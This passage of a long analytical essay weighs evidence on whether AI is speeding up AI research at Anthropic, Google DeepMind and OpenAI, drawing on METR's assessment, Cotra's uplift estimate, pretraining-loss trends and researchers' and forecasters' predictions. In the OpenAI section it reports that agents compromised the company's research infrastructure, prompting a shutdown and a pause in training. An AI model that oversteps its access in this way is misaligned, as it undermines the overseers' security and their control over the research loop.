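Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so speeding up the researchers doesn't speed up algorithmic progress by the same amount. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally. Under that assumption, progress in the standard formula is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

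Finally, Cotra accounts for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner. The uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so she raises her estimate to about 10, though she warns that this figure is very uncertain. An uplift of 10 is as if everyone at Anthropic experienced ten days for each day outside. It doesn't mean that each researcher now has the output of a team of ten, since ten people get in one another's way.

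The table applies her first two steps to each estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up. The lower figure in each range assumes that algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, and the higher figure assumes that they contributed equally. Every row assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Pace of progress compared with before | Where the figure comes from | Algorithms must improve | Researchers must work |
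|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest of METR's analyses | 1.15–1.2 times as fast | 1.3–1.4 times as fast |
| 1.4 times | Models from all developers | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 1.63 times | dprkay's slope after a jump | 1.9–2.3 times | 3.8–5.1 times |
| 1.9 times | METR's main estimate | 2.4–2.8 times | 5.5–7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | Highest of METR's analyses | 3.9–4.8 times | 15–23 times |

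Small disagreements about the pace of progress imply large disagreements about how much faster researchers work. Under one of METR's two explanations for the 1.4 figure, researchers work about three times as fast, and under the other they work more than five times as fast.

Cotra's first step treats a doubling in the rate at which models gain points on the index as a doubling in the growth of effective compute. This seems sound if the index tracks general ability, but scores could rise faster just because the company has found better ways to train models for the kinds of tasks in the index.

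The second step assumes that labour and compute matter equally, but Cotra offers no measurement to support this. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, equal importance implies that researchers are 6.25 times as productive. That figure falls to about 4 if labour counts for two-thirds, and rises to nearly 16 if it counts for one-third. If labour can hardly replace compute at all, as one side of the dispute over bottlenecks holds, then no increase in researchers' speed could have produced the doubling, and there would be reason to look for another cause.

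The third step may even understate the effect. If steady progress used to require research effort to double every year, progress at 2.5 times the pace requires it to double about every five months. If people and compute keep growing at their old rates, AI has to make up the difference, and Cotra's formula squares that difference. A starting uplift of 6.25 then has to reach about 10 after three months and about 18 after six. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, a year before its assessment, although AI may not have been the main cause at first. So on these assumptions, the uplift should either be well above 10 or have begun more recently than the index suggests.

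Cotra notes that her figure agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff of an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models. These reports are weak support, because Anthropic itself thought the fourfold estimate in March was too high. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also reports that METR's second trial couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. A tenfold uplift is possible, but the public evidence is also compatible with threefold. Either would be a large effect on research that people still direct.

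### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

A month before METR's assessment appeared, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the company's own AI progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company had found no significant speed-up. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and greater investment by the organisation.

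According to Huxiu, AI also completed most of this company's code changes, 91.3 per cent as of September, but only 11.9 per cent of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into the shared code) were fully autonomous. For the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts by hand.

The company counts a pull request as fully autonomous if people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. The 88 per cent figure can therefore overstate people's share of the work, because a change that the AI writes and tests counts as human-steered if an engineer sends three short messages about it. The definition can also understate people's contribution, since a single instruction may contain the only good idea in the change. The two percentages together are still more informative than the share of code alone, because they separate writing from steering.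 Google DeepMind has reported a larger share of AI-written code than Anthropic but no significant speed-up, which is a good reason not to infer a speed-up from the share of code that AI writes.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term broadly. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that AI helps the company's researchers design networks, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults in the next models. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the loop runs by itself, and he said people would keep overseeing it.

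The two accounts may both be true. The October report used data from before most of the releases Kavukcuoglu was discussing, since the company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, by making several versions of one advance. And AI could be a major factor in progress that isn't speeding up. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may have kept the pace steady. A company may also have reason to play down self-improvement in a safety report and play it up in an interview about its successful products. Google DeepMind could settle the matter by publishing a version of its index that includes the November models.

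### Agents at work in OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than the other companies about how its researchers use AI. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures for its whole research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The median person by use used more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and people in the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

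These figures measure how much people use AI, not how much they get out of it. An agent that works all day on a bad idea counts as much as one that works all day and solves a problem. Spending is a worse measure than time because it also rises when people switch to a more expensive model. Willison (2026) noticed that median spending stayed near $150 a day into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, usage may jump with each new model instead of growing smoothly, and a trend line fitted to a few months of data would be of little use.

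The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress. In August 2026, people at OpenAI who ran experiments were each running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute also grew significantly over that period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without help from agents.

OpenAI has some modest evidence that agents are doing work that used to take people's time. Several teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined on an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. Nobody had a reason to exaggerate these numbers, and they concern a real obstacle to research, but they cover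 only that one obstacle.

Agents have made much less difference to decisions about what to research. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by the kind of work it was for. The amount grew for every kind between January and August, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. This measure probably exaggerates the gap, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But people still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to scale up or pause a system.

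They used that last power in July. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on Astra again because the model might be skilled at hacking. Computing for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent within a week, but researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop by moving to other models. By those figures, total computing for this kind of training fell by only about 2 per cent. People can evidently still stop a particular line of research at OpenAI, but slowing down the whole loop would take broader limits.

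### A sudden fall in prediction errors

In November, OpenAI released a measure of its models' quality that doesn't depend on tests or staff surveys. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that companies track how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pachocki hopes a shared measure will help companies agree on safety standards, and says this outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

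The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigns to the next word, which in his example is "chocolate". Then do the same throughout a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

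OpenAI tested how well its models predicted tokens in a fixed sample of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. A perfect predictor would score 0. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37 per cent chance, GPT-4 40 per cent and the third model 47 per cent. Small changes in the score can evidently accompany large changes in what a model can do.

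Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the compute and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

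During the slow period, OpenAI made progress that loss after pretraining doesn't measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, almost three years later. Yet it was far more capable, because OpenAI had improved its later training and taught its models to reason before answering. Part of the sevenfold acceleration may therefore come from pretraining progress resuming after a stall, while overall progress sped up by much less.

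The measurement is also open to doubt. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score, and OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible. OpenAI also admits that its sample of text is small.

If the acceleration is real, its cause is still unclear. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company found better methods or trained bigger models. Even that chart couldn't show whether people or agents had found the methods. The steep fall began several months before agents' working time overtook that of OpenAI's people, which makes it harder to credit the agents with starting it.

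### Longer tasks, and tests that run out

METR's time horizon, measured here at a 50 per cent success rate, can be compared across companies. Anthropic reports that it used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which raises annual growth from about 3-fold to 8-fold. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's figures for 2026, puts the recent rate at about 10-fold a year.

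Anthropic illustrates the trend with its own models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of 12 hours. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, so these three models alone would suggest a slowdown. The case for acceleration depends on the longer series, in which growth was slower before 2024.

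The same analysis of METR's figures offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have helped. Companies began to use much more of their compute for reinforcement learning, which had previously received very little, and the first large increases brought quick gains. Once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable part of the total, the compute used for it can't keep growing so fast, so the trend should slow in 2026 or 2027, whereas an acceleration caused by AI's help with research should continue. So far METR reports no slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still rising fast but are getting harder to measure. By the spring, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so those tasks won't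 settle whether progress has sped up.

### Why the companies differ, and how much people still do

The companies disagree partly because they measure different things. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each use an internal index, and OpenAI has published the loss of its base models. METR's figure for Anthropic includes unreleased models, which the public can't compare with other companies' unreleased models. The baselines also differ. OpenAI got its sevenfold figure by comparing 2026 with a slow period for pretraining, while METR compared 2026 with a period when Anthropic's models were already improving quickly.

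AI may also have actually sped up Anthropic more than Google DeepMind. Anthropic's researchers could have better agents or have learned to use them better, or they may have been short of labour while Google DeepMind was short of something else. No one can test these explanations with the published figures. The companies would have to report, for the same dates, their models' scores on a common index, their compute, their staff and the work done by AI.

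On the scale from human-only to machine-only research, all three companies are in the middle. The last column gives the nearest step.

| Company | What AI does | What people still do | Measured change of pace | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Writes over 80% of merged code; runs experiments towards a set goal | Choose problems, review code, decide which results to trust | About 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Human-directed on well-defined work, AI-assisted elsewhere |
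| OpenAI | Works 3.1 days for each human workday, mostly on code, technical help and monitoring | Set priorities; step in during over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Loss falling about 7 times as fast since February 2026, cause unknown | Much the same |
| Google DeepMind | Completes 91.3% of code changes | Steer or contribute to 88.1% of pull requests | No significant speed-up as of October 2026 | Mostly AI-assisted |

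Every change of pace in the table is therefore that of a human-machine team. It doesn't show how the machines would do alone, or whether Anthropic's progress passes the test for self-sustaining acceleration. Claude's success rate gives a rough idea of what would happen without the people. Suppose a research project consists of ten open-ended tasks, each of which has to succeed before the next can start. An agent that succeeds 76 per cent of the time saves a great deal of work if an engineer catches its failures. If nobody catches them, and the agent can't recover by itself, all ten tasks succeed only about 6 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per task, that rises to about 74 per cent. In work of this kind, the step from a team to machines alone could therefore come quite suddenly, after a long period in which better agents had seemed only to make the engineers' job easier.

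## What researchers and forecasters expect

Company records cover research that people still direct, so they can't show what will happen once AI does much more of it. Researchers' and forecasters' opinions about that are weaker evidence than measurements, but some of these people work with unreleased models every day, and others have a record of predictions that anyone can check.

### Twenty-five researchers

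*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers from August and September 2025. The interviewers had invited 182 people, found through papers, conference workshops and personal contacts. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The interviewers used a machine-only definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI develops better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself and "no longer requires human intervention".

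Field and colleagues do not report how many people expected an explosion. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this does not mean that all 20 expected an explosion. Many of them worried because faster AI research would bring other dangers sooner, which could happen without an explosion.

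Eleven of the researchers mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two of them thought AI could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell which were good. A company researcher agreed that judgement was the decisive ability but expected models to acquire it. The researcher argued that human time will stop limiting progress once a model can evaluate its own answers.

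Seventeen people described much the same sequence: AI first speeds up coding, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects. They therefore expected human-machine teams to come first, but they disagreed about how long that stage would last. One professor thought that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

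Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. Each group had reasons for its view besides the evidence. Company researchers had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The divide isn't absolute, since the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

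The sample was small and not random. One researcher developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted some of the answers into them. The interviews took place just before October 2025, when METR thinks Anthropic's progress began to speed up, so some of the 25 interviewees may have changed their minds since.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the signatories, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, though it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. The signatures are good evidence of concern inside the companies, but the statement includes no probabilities, and nobody knows how many colleagues declined to sign.

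### A threefold acceleration by 2029

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds from eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in predicting world events. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown fivefold a year over those six years, for example, it would have to grow 125-fold a year over the two.

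The median expert gave a threefold acceleration by 2029 a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 per cent. Both groups then made a second forecast, assuming that AI had become better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent and the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent, so both groups still thought the acceleration unlikely. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement between them.

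Some of that caution comes from the deadline. If progress ran at twice the old rate for one year, it would have to run at four times the old rate the next year for the two years to qualify. A forecaster could therefore expect a large acceleration and still answer no. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

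The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained when METR asked both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything people can, while the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. The exact medians mean little, because only 18 people took part and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, but the gap between the groups is large enough to be harder to dismiss.

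### Older dates

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, but none did. Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. As of December 2026 it has not, though four years remain. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, but people still set the research priorities at the companies that build it.

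Vinge also expected that if the singularity were never going to happen, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress. Transistor counts kept rising long after that. If the singularity were approaching, he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until real technological unemployment arrived. AI now does a good deal of high-level work, but mass unemployment hasn't followed.

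Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 is too far off to judge. He expected a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" by that year, with people merged with their machines. Nothing like the brain robots he described is in use. He also expected brain scanning to help produce a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Developers had built very capable AI by then without such a model, so his timing has been more accurate than his account of how AI would be developed.

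### Who has been right recently

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months.

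Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent that September.

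Most forecasters correctly predicted, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on national output or employment. The record is therefore a reason to take company researchers' predictions seriously when they concern what AI will soon be able to do, but not when they concern how fast society will change. It consists mostly of predictions about test scores and other short-range outcomes, and includes none about whether AI progress would sustain its own acceleration.

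### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* he describes telling a system to make a better version of itself, which it then does "completely autonomously". Clark is forecasting machine-only research, but not its speed. His forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion if each successor took a year and brought a smaller improvement than the last. Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, but Axios calls Anthropic's warnings a "positioning play" by a company that has built its brand on responsibility.

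*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known dated forecast. In its scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people generally, but their medians were somewhat later because the possible dates extend much further after 2027 than before it.

They have revised their dates several times since. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. At 65 per cent, the scenario's events for 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has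 an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

They had based that date largely on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added a method based on uplift. The method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. Their dates hardly changed.

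Forecasts changed a great deal in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

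The new dates, like Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift, depend heavily on METR's assessment. Lifland and his co-authors take it to mean that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, their most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but mostly by extending recent trends, several of them from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and the case for moving the dates so far would be much weaker.

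By definition, a company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This definition compares AI alone with people alone and leaves out teams of both. Deep Blue passed the equivalent test in chess in 1997, and people working with computers still beat computers alone ten years later. Even if Lifland and his co-authors are right about 2027, human-machine teams could remain the best way to do AI research well after that.

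### When institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November 2026, the same day as that forecast. They argued that human and organisational change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies.

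Their argument doesn't depend on humans continuing to do AI research. If automated researchers found a thousand promising drugs in a year, clinical trials would still take years, hospitals would still have to change how they work, and regulators would still have to decide what to approve. Kapoor and colleagues treat such delays as problems to work on, for instance by asking whether computer simulations could replace part of drug testing. Clark agrees that today's institutions are an obstacle. He says they have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates, and he wants to widen them.

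They also doubt that AI research is close to full automation, because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with a clear test of success and open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The rejections are evidence that agents cannot work as independent scientists, but a company can improve its models without producing publishable papers.

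The argument about institutions is strongest for benefits that need many people's cooperation. It is weaker inside an AI company, as is Hanson's point about slow adoption, and it hardly applies to harms such as cyberattacks, which need nobody's approval.

### Forecasts of different events

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different events. In 2023, for instance, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when all human labour would be automated, and their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. That was 48 years earlier than the date from the previous year's survey, which suggests that few respondents had a settled view.

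| Event | Forecast | Could people still take part in AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median in April 2026: mid-2028 | Yes, in choosing and judging research |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues: likely in 2027 | Yes, if teams still do better |
| A model fully trains its successor | Clark: over 60% by the end of 2028 | Not in training that successor |
| Threefold acceleration over two years | METR's pilot: 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 | Yes |
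| Greater-than-human intelligence | Vinge: by 2030 | Yes, if it comes from amplifying people |
| People merged with machines | Kurzweil: 2045 | Yes, as part of merged minds |
| All labour automated | AI Impacts' 2023 survey: 50% by 2116 | Only by choice |
| Society transformed | Kapoor and colleagues: no date; institutions set the pace | Yes |

Most of these forecasts could come true together. For example, AI might outdo human researchers in 2027 and train its own successor in 2028 without tripling the pace of progress, while hospitals and courts change slowly. If someone gives Clark's event a 60 per cent chance, and a threefold acceleration a 50 per cent chance of following it, the chance of both is only 30 per cent.

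The table gives no odds for self-sustaining acceleration, which the argument for a singularity depends on. The November update predicts an intelligence explosion in 2027 in its full title, but its odds are only for what AI will be able to do. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the returns to research and on how well labour can replace compute, and people don't learn either of these just by working at an AI company. Researchers who agree may also be relying on the same evidence. For example, a survey of a thousand people who had all read METR's assessment of Anthropic would mostly measure how convincing they found it.
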